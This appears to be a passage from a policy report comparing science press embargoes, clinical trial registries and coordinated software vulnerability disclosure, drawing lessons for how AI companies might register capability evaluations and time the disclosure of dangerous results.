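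Defenders of embargoes mostly argue that they make reporting more accurate. Ginger Pinholster of the AAAS told Cartwright that when one outlet breaks an embargo, the others "scramble to catch up" and sometimes publish flawed articles. The errors about Mars support this, although the scientists' enforced silence contributed to them. Kiernan replies that reporters cover court rulings, tax bills and plane crashes without any embargo, and that a reporter given a week may not spend it on the story. Even Peter Wrobel of *Nature* conceded that most stories do not need three days. Time to check also does little good if the errors are in the press release. Lemke and colleagues summarise research by Sumner and colleagues, which found that exaggeration in health news was strongly associated with exaggeration in the press releases behind it. None of this research makes the comparison needed to test the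 defenders' claim, between the accuracy of embargoed stories and that of similar stories written without an embargo.

The other defence of embargoes is that they give reporters equal access. David Dickson, the editor of a website on science in developing countries, argued that an embargo helps reporters there, who have fewer resources and could not compete to publish first. But access is equal only among the reporters whom the journal admits. In 2024 NEJM restricted early access for outlets that write for clinicians, on the grounds that their articles summarise what clinicians can read in the journal itself. Ivan Oransky, a doctor and journalist who has held senior posts at medical news outlets, said that NEJM seemed to regard anyone writing for clinicians as competition, according to a news report that the blog Awesome Capital (2024) reposted.

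Critics also object that journals gain weekly publicity from research that taxpayers often fund. Kiernan would let scientists and reporters discuss a paper as soon as it passes peer review. Journals would no longer control the timing and reporters would lose their head start, but papers would still be checked for quality first.

### Trading on advance copies

People who see a result early can also trade shares on it. Physics Today's *Insider trading on physics secrets* (2011) reproduces a warning, printed in bold on *Nature*'s press releases, that anyone who trades on their contents may be guilty of insider trading. *Do Physicians/Researchers Trade Stock Based on Privileged Information?* (2021) notes that nobody had systematically measured trading on advance copies of trial results from journals and conferences, largely because it is hard to verify.

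*Biotechnology stock prices before public announcements* compared drug companies' share prices 120 days and 3 days before the results of late-stage trials were announced. Shares had risen by an average of 27% in companies whose drugs succeeded and fallen by 4% in those whose drugs failed. A 2011 study of 23 successful and 36 failed cancer drug trials, described in International Business Times' *Before Negative Clinical Trial Announcements, Stock Prices Dip*, also found that prices moved differently before good and bad results. These patterns are consistent with leaks, but over four months the leaks could have come from many people inside a trial, and well-informed investors may simply have guessed right.

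Better evidence comes from embargoes on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, which accredited news agencies receive shortly before the public does. Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016) found that trading in stock-index futures during the embargo tended to go in the direction that the announcement later moved the market. They found no sign of informed trading before the embargo began, which suggests that the early release was the source of the leak. Interest-rate decisions move markets far more than most scientific papers do, but an AI company's headline capability result might also move them a great deal.

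Embargoes can also leave the public less informed than traders. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) used to send study abstracts to its 19,000 members weeks before its annual meeting. According to the American Journalism Review, traders on Wall Street also got them, but ASCO's rules barred reporters from publishing the abstracts even if they got them from someone else.

### Breaks and penalties

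Cartwright says no law obliges reporters to keep an embargo. Kiernan thinks they have a legal as well as an ethical duty to honour agreements with their sources, but journals enforce embargoes by controlling access rather than by going to court. *Nature* removes offenders from its press list. The *ACC21 Media Communication Policies* of the American College of Cardiology, whose annual meeting is a major venue for heart research, allowed the college to drop research from the programme, expel people or companies from the meeting, revoke press credentials and withdraw embargoed access for a year.

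The American College of Cardiology has punished both researchers and reporters. In 2007 the cardiologist Martin Leon gave away the result of the COURAGE trial, which found that for many patients with stable heart disease, drugs were as effective as stents at preventing heart attacks and deaths. His remarks appeared on the *Wall Street Journal*'s website, and NEJM and the college lifted their embargoes a day early. According to KevinMD's *COURAGE trial* (2007), Leon blamed an "overly enthusiastic reporter" for misreading opinions as disclosures. Peck (2007) reported in *American College of Cardiology Sanctions Martin Leon, M.D* that the college barred him from presenting, reviewing or sitting on panels at its 2008 meeting.

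In 2019 Reuters broke the embargo on two trials of replacement heart valves, and their early release dominated that year's American College of Cardiology meeting, according to TCTMD's *My Takeaways From ACC 2019* (2019). Reuters said the break was inadvertent. The college revoked its reporters' access to the next annual meeting, but NEJM, which had published both papers, imposed no penalty. Oransky has recorded these and other decisions on the blog Embargo Watch, in posts including *We asked them to honor our embargo, but they chose not to*.

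Other penalties have been light. In 2007 the World Health Organization cut the *New York Times* off from embargoed material for two weeks, which The Scientist called "probably apt". Within days someone broke another WHO embargo. Oransky, in *WHO media sanctions have little effect*, identified two likely culprits, including a news site in Tonga. In 2016 the German journalist Philipp Hummel, who had used EurekAlert! for six years, accidentally published a story too soon. Hummel told Vence that the AAAS responded with a warning and a few months of monitoring.

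Embargo Watch also reports that JAMA blacklisted the reporter Pat Anstett in 2002 over a story about a forthcoming study, although Anstett had broken no agreement and had relied on independent reporting, not embargoed material. JAMA's publisher, the American Medical Association, took a milder view years later when a news outlet revealed one of its reports a day early. The association said it had asked the outlet to wait, but that refusing was "certainly their right".

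The blog lists the breaks Oransky learned of but doesn't count the embargoes that reporters kept, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The rate is probably low, since journals promote papers every week and Cartwright describes major breaks as rare. But the threat of sanctions is weakest for the biggest stories. Whitehouse told Cartwright that the BBC would publish a "humdinger of a story" and argue later, because losing the BBC's coverage would hurt *Nature* more than losing the press releases would hurt the BBC.

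Once one outlet has published, the embargo holder usually releases the paper to everyone, although whoever broke the embargo keeps the scoop. *Science* did this "effectively immediately" after someone broke its embargo on a study of Arctic dogs, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* did it when an author's institute posted a press release days early. Keeping the embargo would punish only the reporters who had honored it, and would leave the public with one outlet's version and no paper to check it against.

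### Dolly the sheep

In February 1997 *Nature* was about to publish a paper reporting the first cloning of an adult mammal. Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues in Scotland had kept the cloned lamb, Dolly, secret for seven months, according to Mental Floss. *Nature* included the paper in a press release sent out on Friday 21 February, under embargo until seven o'clock the following Wednesday evening. Late on Saturday the team received calls warning that a British newspaper, the *Observer*, would run the story the next day. The story appeared on its front page more than three days before the embargo was due to end.

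McKie (1997), in *Scientists clone adult sheep*, reported that researchers had produced a lamb from a cell taken from a sheep's udder. McKie also raised the prospect of human cloning and said that British law would forbid it. Front pages around the world soon carried the news. Publishing the story was a defection from the embargo whether or not McKie had relied on *Nature*'s press release.

The damage was limited. Unlike the early stories about Mars, McKie's account of the experiment was right, and the authors kept the credit and their paper in *Nature*. They lost time to prepare, and other reporters lost days they had planned to spend researching their stories. The episode shows that an embargo gives little protection to a result that editors everywhere want on the front page. If the paper had contained something dangerous, the three lost days could have mattered much more.

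### Close-hold embargoes

An ordinary embargo lets reporters show a paper to independent experts before writing about it. A "close-hold" embargo forbids this, which removes an embargo's main benefit to accuracy and leaves the source in control of the first day's coverage.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used an embargo in April 2014 for its proposed rules on electronic cigarettes. It briefed selected reporters a day early on condition that they not talk to industry or public-health groups until the formal release. Seife (2016), in *How the FDA Manipulates the Media*, describes how NPR's Rob Stein told officials that editors were "uncomfortable" with the ban on seeking reaction and asked for some leeway. The FDA refused, so Stein had to accept the condition or miss the briefing.

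The public learned of the condition because a *New York Times* reporter mentioned it in a story. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, Margaret Sullivan, then the newspaper's public editor, wrote that the idea "gives many journalists the creeps". The FDA had tried a close-hold embargo in 2011. After reporters complained, it adopted a written policy allowing them to contact outsiders, but according to Reason, it then secretly broke that policy. Documents obtained by Scientific American showed that the FDA also shut out major outlets, including Fox News. MercatorNet's *Manipulating science news* reported that an FDA media official later promised that the practice would end.

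Reporters could not easily punish the FDA for ignoring its own rules, because an outlet that refused to take part would have missed a story its competitors ran. Researchers used the same method in 2012, when they offered reporters early access to a study linking genetically modified maize to tumours in rats on condition that the reporters did not consult other scientists. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, treats this as an abuse of a system that otherwise works reasonably well. If an AI company imposed the same condition when briefing reporters on a new capability, the first stories would contain only the company's account of the evidence.

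### AlphaGo, and companies that publish for themselves

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 at the board game Go. No program had previously beaten a professional at the full game without a handicap. DeepMind said nothing publicly about the match until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published its paper, and more than 200 outlets covered the result.

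Hours before DeepMind's announcement, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company's researchers were getting close to beating a master with their own Go program (Zuckerberg, 2016, *Zuckerberg Facebook post and video about FB's AI Progress on Go*). The post linked to a paper that Facebook had first put online in November 2015 and had just updated. HAL 90210 (2016), in the *Guardian* column *No Go*, accused Zuckerberg of trying to upstage DeepMind. Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook in the race* (2016) said that Facebook "may have gotten wind" of the announcement and rushed out the update, which contained typing errors.

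The timing is suspicious, but the only evidence that Facebook knew is one hedged sentence with no named source. A leak was possible, since *Nature* normally gives reporters a paper about a week before publication and they often ask other experts for comment. Even if Facebook knew, it broke no embargo, because it published its own work and disclosed nothing about AlphaGo. Journals have no rule against a rival moving up its own announcement. If Facebook was trying to pre-empt DeepMind, it failed because DeepMind had a much stronger result.

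DeepMind accepted *Nature*'s timetable because it wanted the paper in *Nature*. A company that announces a result on its own website does not need a journal's permission and has no advance access to lose. Newswatch's *It's out of vogue, but the news embargo still makes sense* (2015) quotes Gruber's observation, in a Reuters Institute study, that every corporation can now publish at any hour. Such a company may still brief reporters under embargo, but it then controls the embargo. It can drop reporters who publish early, and it can bring the release forward if it hears that a rival is about to announce. A journal could in principle refuse a paper that the company submitted afterwards. But *Nature* now accepts work that has already appeared as a preprint, and a company that has already received press coverage may not want a journal paper at all.

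## Trial registries: compliance audits

A clinical trial registry sets a deadline for publishing results, whereas a journal embargo sets the earliest time at which anyone may publish them. Because researchers register a trial before it begins, anyone can see when its results are missing and how late they are.

Reformers argued for trial registries mainly by pointing to hidden results. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) notes that in 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit for suppressing trials in which its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thinking in children. Critics also accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that a class of painkillers that included Vioxx raised the risk of heart disease.

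### How a trial's results fall due

A registry entry names the sponsor, the organisation legally responsible for the trial, and lists the outcomes the researchers will measure. The primary outcome is the main one, such as the number of heart attacks within two years. Researchers have to name it in advance because a trial that measures many outcomes will probably show an effect on at least one by chance. If they test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

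US law gives a trial's sponsor one year from the primary completion date to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the national registry. The primary completion date is the day researchers take the final measurement of the primary outcome. If that day was 1 March 2025, the sponsor had to post the results by 1 March 2026, whether or not the drug worked or a journal had accepted the paper.

A sponsor can obtain a "certificate of delay", mainly when regulators have not yet approved the product for sale. This is the closest thing in the system to an embargo. It lets the sponsor keep the results private for longer, up to a limit, but everyone can still see that the trial exists.

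### The journal editors' refusal and the 2007 law

ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members edit leading medical journals, announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it. The deadline was 13 September 2005. Deborah Zarin, who ran the registry, explained in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that researchers had to register a trial before the first participant joined.

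Zarin and colleagues compared the registry in May 2005 and October 2005. As Ganguli recounts in *A Question of Quality*, the number of registered trials rose by 73% in those five months, and the number of organisations supplying entries nearly tripled. The increase was sharpest among universities. Many of the new entries were presumably for trials already under way, and there was no comparison group, but it is hard to think of a cause other than the journal editors' registration requirement that would have acted so quickly. The editors had no legal power, but they controlled publication, which academic researchers badly wanted.

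Journals still publish some trials that break the editors' rule requiring advance registration. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017 and found that researchers had registered only 698 (64%) in advance. Journals published articles on 750 of the trials, so at least 52 published trials had broken the rule. Not every journal follows the editors' policy, and researchers rejected by one journal can try another.

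The editors' policy dealt with registration, and in 2007 Congress also required sponsors of certain trials to report results. For a decade, lawyers and researchers disagreed about which trials the law covered. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled most of the disagreement, and the first results under it were due in January 2018.

### How many sponsors report

For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre wrote a program that applied the rule's definitions to the entire registry as of 16 September 2019. Of 316,342 trials, 4,209 were due to report results. The program excluded 666 trials with certificates of delay and any trial whose status was unclear.

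| Results in the registry | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not at all | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The deadline had some effect. Submissions rose steeply as it approached, and the median trial reported after 424 days, 59 days late. But the share reporting on time stopped improving in July 2018.

After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities had. Experience mattered more than the type of sponsor. Sponsors with the most registered trials had about twelve times the odds of those with the fewest. US government trials had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4%.

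This pattern suggests that many sponsors fail to report because no one on their staff is responsible for it. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist, although as lawyers in this field they have reason to judge potential clients leniently. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". An audit of dates cannot distinguish between these explanations. A missing result would look more suspicious from a large AI company than from a small hospital, because the company would have less excuse for not reporting.

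More recent figures are somewhat better. In April 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, by the trial-reporting campaign group TranspariMED, cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. The estimates differ partly because determining whether the law applies requires a close look at each trial's files. Outsiders can't always do this, since the registry keeps one relevant fact confidential for commercial reasons. Neither figure proves that sponsors have become more punctual since 2019, because the older trials have had more time to report late.

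Trial results are often posted late, even for approved drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took more than a year to post on average. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that in the European Union, which has its own registry and deadlines, sponsors post only 48% of results by the legal deadline.

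### Fines allowed and fines imposed

The current maximum fine, listed in eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table*, is $15,107 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus $15,107 for each day a violation continues beyond 30 days after official notice. A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year could owe about $5.1 million. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fine.

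The FDA begins enforcement with a private warning, called a pre-notice, that gives the sponsor 30 days to fix the problem, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020). It then reviews the case and may issue a formal, public notice of noncompliance. The FDA can seek a fine only if the sponsor fails to act within another 30 days.

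Wicks and Clissold count 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the table of notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed no penalties. In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*). TranspariMED's account, updated in November, still records no fines. The daily fine starts only after a formal notice, so almost none of the sponsors that missed the deadline have ever been at risk of paying it.

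The FDA told DeVito and colleagues in 2018 that its goal was "voluntary compliance" without legal action. When a campaign group petitioned for fines, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but declined to impose penalties, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Limited staff time also affects enforcement. On 30 March 2026 the FDA e-mailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, and later said that automated messages took fewer resources than reviewing cases one by one.

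Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expects the e-mails to prompt the reporting of hundreds of missing results, and says that similar reminders have worked in Europe. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania would rather the FDA "just drop the hammer on this". Bruckner plans to obtain the list of recipients and name those that still fail to report, which should help show how well reminders work.

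Outsiders already do some of the regulator's job. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website from the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, lists overdue trials and their sponsors, and ranks the sponsors. The institute cannot fine anyone, but the site makes missed deadlines easier to notice.

The editors got a faster response than the FDA has, without issuing fines. Their task was easier, because registering a trial takes much less work than reporting its results and does not reveal whether the drug failed. But their penalty also applied automatically when they received a paper on an unregistered trial, while the FDA has to investigate each case and then decide to act. An AI registry would need a similarly automatic penalty. Journals could not impose it, since AI companies can publish their own work, but a government or a large customer could refuse to buy a model from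 a company with overdue results.

### Outcomes switched after registration

A sponsor can meet the deadline and still avoid reporting the result it promised. It may drop the primary outcome, demote it to a secondary one, or add a new outcome that looks better. Researchers call this outcome switching. Some changes have good reasons, so the usual standard requires authors to declare and explain them.

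*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared each paper with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began, and accepted any change that the paper declared. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without declaring them as new.

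Of the 67 trials, 58 had some discrepancy that needed correcting. Most of the missing outcomes were secondary, and 54 trials reported every primary outcome somewhere in the paper. The other 13 are more serious because each left out a primary outcome, which the researchers had named as a main purpose of the trial.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 papers, and the journals published 23 of the letters. NEJM and JAMA rejected every letter, and *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish those it accepted. All five journals officially endorsed the reporting standard that the papers had breached. The editors had made registration a condition of publication, but they were much less willing to check papers against the registry.

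An AI company could switch outcomes just as easily. Suppose it registers a test of whether a model can break into a simulated company network without help, but reports the model's score on a multiple-choice quiz about computer security instead. It has published a cybersecurity result by the due date, but readers still don't know whether the model can carry out an attack.

### Registering an AI evaluation

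To prevent this, an entry would have to identify the exact model version, the tasks, the primary outcome and the score that would count as dangerous. It would also have to fix the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing power that testers use to draw out a model's abilities. A model that fails on one attempt may succeed on one of a hundred, so a company that can set the number of attempts afterwards can pick the number that gives the result it wants.

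Researchers have begun to write standards for reporting this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers how companies report chemical and biological tests in the documents that accompany their models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) offers VERSIO-AI, a checklist for reporting tests of a named model on a practical task, including details of elicitation. These standards improve published reports but do not help readers notice when a report is missing.

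*Evaluation Cards* (2026) comes closer to registration because it covers whether a test's developers published a time-stamped plan before they finished building it, and whether the plan stated the intended claims, the methods and the rules for choosing tasks. A company could do all of this and still withhold the result, so a registry would also need a deadline for reporting results.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses preregistration to limit p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers first ran their tests on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the full protocol and the rules for deciding which future models from four companies would qualify. They then tested the six qualifying models released afterwards, treating the first as the confirmatory test and the other five as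 exploratory. They could not have adjusted the protocol to suit these models, which were not yet available at registration.

A company testing its own AI model is harder to hold to a plan than the sponsor of a drug trial. A drug trial involves patients, hospitals and ethics committees, so many people know when it starts. An AI company can run a test overnight and register it the next morning only if it likes the score. To prevent this, the company could be required to register the test before the model finishes training, or an outside evaluator could keep the tasks secret until the company has registered.

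The company would also need a reporting deadline that it could not easily postpone. The nearest equivalent of the primary completion date is the day testers finish the last planned run, but a company could delay that day indefinitely by leaving one run undone. A better rule would count from the last planned run or from when staff first use the model for ordinary work, whichever comes first. A one-year deadline would be too long. Six models qualified for the March protocol within about three months, so a result published after a year could easily describe a model its maker had already replaced.

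Registration works best for planned tests. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and a company may not know in advance what such testing will find. It could register the general area under test, but a discovery outside that area would need another rule, such as the incident-reporting laws that some governments have adopted for AI. With headline results, the usual gap is that companies announce successes and say little about failures. Mathematicians have asked AI laboratories to report their failed attempts too, and a registry could show whether the laboratories do so.

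### What an entry can give away

A detailed public entry could be dangerous. An entry such as "Test whether the model can recover keys from cipher X using method Y" would suggest a line of attack to readers and show rivals where the company expected to succeed. A vaguer entry, such as "cryptography tests, set 3", reveals less but gives the company more room to switch outcomes. The company could deposit the full plan with a trusted body and publish only the vague version. It could also publish a hash of the plan combined with a random string, then reveal the plan and the string later.

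A result still missing after its due date is also informative, and more so when companies publish more of their harmless results. Suppose 10% of registered tests find something dangerous, and companies withhold those results but publish all the harmless ones on time. A missing result would then prove that the test found something dangerous. Now suppose companies also fail to publish 36% of the harmless results, the same share that was missing from the US trial registry in 2019. The chance that a missing result is dangerous falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.36), or about 24%.

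If companies requested certificates of delay only after finding something dangerous, the request would reveal the finding. To prevent this, the delay would have to apply to every test in a category, whatever the result. For example, all cyberattack tests might have a 90-day embargo, during which defenders could see the results. Outsiders could then infer nothing from a 90-day silence. If defenders needed longer in a particular case, the extension would still hint at a dangerous result, but they would already have had three months to prepare.

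### An end date that others can check

DeVito and colleagues could audit thousands of sponsors without anyone's cooperation because the registry showed when each result was due. Outsiders could not audit an embargo that lasts "until the risk has passed" in the same way, because it has no due date and a company could always say that the risk remained. An embargo that must end with an event, such as the release of a patch, can also have a final date that applies if the event never happens.

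An embargo's end date and every change to it have to be public. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old versions of its entries, which let Goldacre and colleagues find out what researchers had planned before a trial began. With a similar history for embargoes, a company could still extend one by two weeks at a time, but everyone could see how often it had done so.

US law also makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their own entries, so a sponsor that appears late only because it entered the wrong date is still in breach. An AI registry could easily copy this rule. Checking dates is quick because a program can do it for a whole registry at once. Checking whether a published result answers the registered question is slower. It took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial, and for a dangerous capability, auditors would need access to evidence that isn't public.

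## Coordinated disclosure of software flaws: patch data and leaks

CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish every flaw reported to it after 45 days, "regardless of the existence or availability of patches". It enforces this deadline by publishing the flaw, not by fining the vendor. Other finders have since adopted their own deadlines, and their records show how well embargoes on dangerous information work in practice.

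### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a small, free program that unpacks compressed files. Dozens of companies build this program into their products. The researcher first reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the code, and explains how to reproduce it. The report may also start the countdown to public disclosure. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, states its deadline in the first message.

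The maintainers then reproduce the flaw and decide whether an attacker could use it. If nobody replies, the researcher can ask CERT/CC for help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report and may decline even a valid one if the flaw is minor or they are short of time. If they accept it, they contact the vendor and start planning publication.

Next the maintainers write and test a patch, and the finder can help. Project Zero often suggests a patch, and has several times seen a vendor's first patch leave part of the flaw in place or introduce a new flaw.

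The maintainers' patch does not protect people who use the code inside another company's product until that company issues its own update. These companies therefore need advance notice. Distributors of Linux, a free operating system that many organisations package in their own versions, share a private mailing list for receiving it. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* asks finders to approach the software's developers first, because the list allows an embargo of at most 14 days and prefers fewer than 7. Stanley (2023) describes a project whose coordinators usually wait until five business days before publication to give such notice.

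Project Zero is warier of advance notice and refuses by default to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

Finally, the maintainers release the patch with an advisory, and the distributors release their updates. The flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, with a public reference number so that everyone knows they are discussing the same problem. Once the embargo ends, a flaw shared on the distributors' list must be disclosed immediately on a public list, according to a summary of the rules on the oss-sec mailing list.

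### Three clocks

| Embargo holder | Time allowed | Counted from | If there is no patch by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | First report | Publishes, unless it has negotiated another date |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days, plus 30 after a fix that met the deadline | Report to vendor | Publishes, after up to 14 days' grace if a fix is close |
| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Report to vendor | Publishes |
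| Linux distributors' list | 14 days at most | First message to the list | The finder must publish |

The distributors' embargo is short because it covers only the last stage. It starts with the first message to their list, whether or not a fix exists, while the team that fixes security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, starts any embargo on the day a fix is ready. A finder who wrote to both on the same day could easily reach the list's time limit before the kernel team had finished, so under the list's rules finders are to wait for the kernel fix before writing to the list.

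Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains why Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days, which were meant to let users install a patch before attackers could read about the flaw. AI models now help attackers work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that Project Zero assumes attackers can do it immediately. However, *SoK* found no clear speed-up in attacks.

The new rule also rewards vendors for patching quickly. Under the old policy, users had 30 days between the patch and the release of the details, whether the vendor patched on day 47 or day 90. Now they get 43 days if the patch comes out on day 47 and none if it comes out on day 90.

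Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires. Willis (2025) introduced this as a trial, meant to alert companies that build the vendor's code into their own products so that they would be ready for the patch. Project Zero thinks that such a notice is of little use to attackers, since all complex software has flaws. That argument is more convincing for large products than for small ones. The first list in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) included two flaws in "Windows", a name that gives an attacker almost no help, and one in the "Dolby Unified Decoder", which has much less code to search.

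Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about early notice. It puts more pressure on vendors, but a notice that doesn't mention severity could cause needless alarm, and Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. An AI company that gave early notice of a dangerous capability in a rival's model would have the same conflict of interest.

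### Why a finder's deadline works

Project Zero's researchers let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade before they joined the team. Many flaws took over six months to fix and some were never fixed, as the model of optimal disclosure described earlier would predict. During an indefinite embargo, customers don't know that they are waiting for a fix, so they can't complain about the delay.

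A deadline set by the finder changes this because the vendor cannot extend it. If the vendor does nothing, its customers will learn about the flaw and the delay on the same day. The threat takes little effort to carry out, and each time Project Zero does so, the next vendor has more reason to believe it. By July 2025, Project Zero had extended the deadline for only 10 of 2,103 issues. One vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

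Deadlines also led some vendors to prioritize Project Zero's reports over more serious ones that had no deadline. When Silvanovich consulted vendors in 2026, they raised this problem again and warned that a company facing an impossible deadline might stop trying to meet it. Project Zero is therefore shortening its deadline in stages.

### What the patch data show

Project Zero says that vendors met its deadline for 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws it had reported up to July 2025, and that the other 95 became public without a patch. Since February 2015, when it introduced a 14-day grace period, the rate has been 96.9%, counting fixes made during the grace period. Vendors fixed 1,629 of those 1,927 flaws (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) in the next two weeks, which suggests that many vendors work to the deadline.

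These figures have no comparison group. Project Zero belongs to one of the world's largest companies, writes unusually good reports, and mostly examines software from vendors that have their own security teams. An unknown researcher who set the same deadline might get much worse results.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compares disclosed and undisclosed flaws, using records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. It found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance per day of finishing a patch for a secret flaw, the patch would take 100 days on average. Disclosure would raise that chance to nearly 2.5% and cut the average to about 40 days. Vendors also responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC had disclosed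 the flaw, which suggests that they take a threat more seriously when it comes from a body their customers listen to. The flaws that became public early may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and the data are about two decades old.

Many more attacks after publication would outweigh the benefit of faster patches. Project Zero argues that disclosing a few unpatched flaws has little effect on attackers in the short term. Most of the flaws it finds are only one part of what a real attack requires, and anyone able to build the other parts could probably find a substitute for the missing one. This argument holds only if unpatched flaws are rarely published and the rest of the attack is hard to build, and AI has weakened both conditions.

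### How often two people find the same flaw

In 2017 two research groups estimated how often rediscovery happens, and got very different answers.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected more than 4,300 flaws from projects including Chrome, Firefox and Android, and looked for flaws that separate people had reported. They concluded that 15% to 20% of flaws are found at least twice within a year. For Android alone, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90 days.

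*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), from the US research institute RAND, draws on much rarer data. A private group that builds attack tools let the researchers study over 200 exploits, most of them for flaws unknown to the vendors. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years.

Part of the gap comes from what each group counted. Herr and colleagues counted a rediscovery whenever a second person reported the same flaw to the vendor. Ablon and Bogart counted one only if it became public, so they missed any that attackers kept secret. The two groups also studied different kinds of flaws. Thousands of people look for flaws in popular browsers to earn rewards, often with similar tools, and they tend to find the same ones. Professional attackers prefer flaws that others are likely to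 miss, and a stockpile naturally contains the ones that have lasted.

The choice between them matters a great deal for an embargo. If rediscovery happens at a steady 5.7% a year, about 14 of every 1,000 flaws will be rediscovered during a 90-day embargo, compared with 200 at the 90-day rate for Android. Neither study directly measures how often attackers already have the flaws that defenders are keeping quiet about, which is what an embargo holder needs to know. Both studies also describe a time when finding a flaw took a skilled person. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports, without giving a rate, that rediscovery is rising as models improve, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

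### The DNS flaw, 2008

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to make DNS servers accept forged answers, which would let an attacker send a bank's customers to a fake site. A server attached a number between 0 and 65,535 to each question, and a forger had to guess it before the real answer arrived. Kaminsky realised that an attacker could ask for one nonexistent name after another and guess again each time until a forgery succeeded.

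Engineers from the main vendors met privately in March and released their patches together on 8 July. The patch made each server send its queries from a randomly chosen port, which gave forgers a second number to guess. Because this made all forgery harder, the patch revealed little about the particular trick. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate in public until a conference talk on 6 August, so that operators would have about four weeks to install the patch.

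They got 13 days. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a researcher who published as Halvar Flake and had not been told the details, posted a nearly correct guess. Matasano, a security company whose staff did know the details, then published a full explanation it had prepared in advance. It soon took the post down and apologised, but copies had spread, and working attack code was available within two days. Kaminsky told everyone to patch immediately.

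Matasano broke the embargo, apparently by mistake. Dullien, who had never agreed to the embargo, worked out the flaw himself. Kaminsky's announcement had made that easier because experts now knew that DNS had a serious flaw worth looking for. The details had stayed secret for months while only the engineers fixing the flaw knew it existed, but they leaked less than two weeks after the public learned of it. An AI company that announces a dangerous result but withholds the method is in the same position as Kaminsky after 8 July, except that it usually has no patch to offer.

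### KRACK and OpenBSD, 2017

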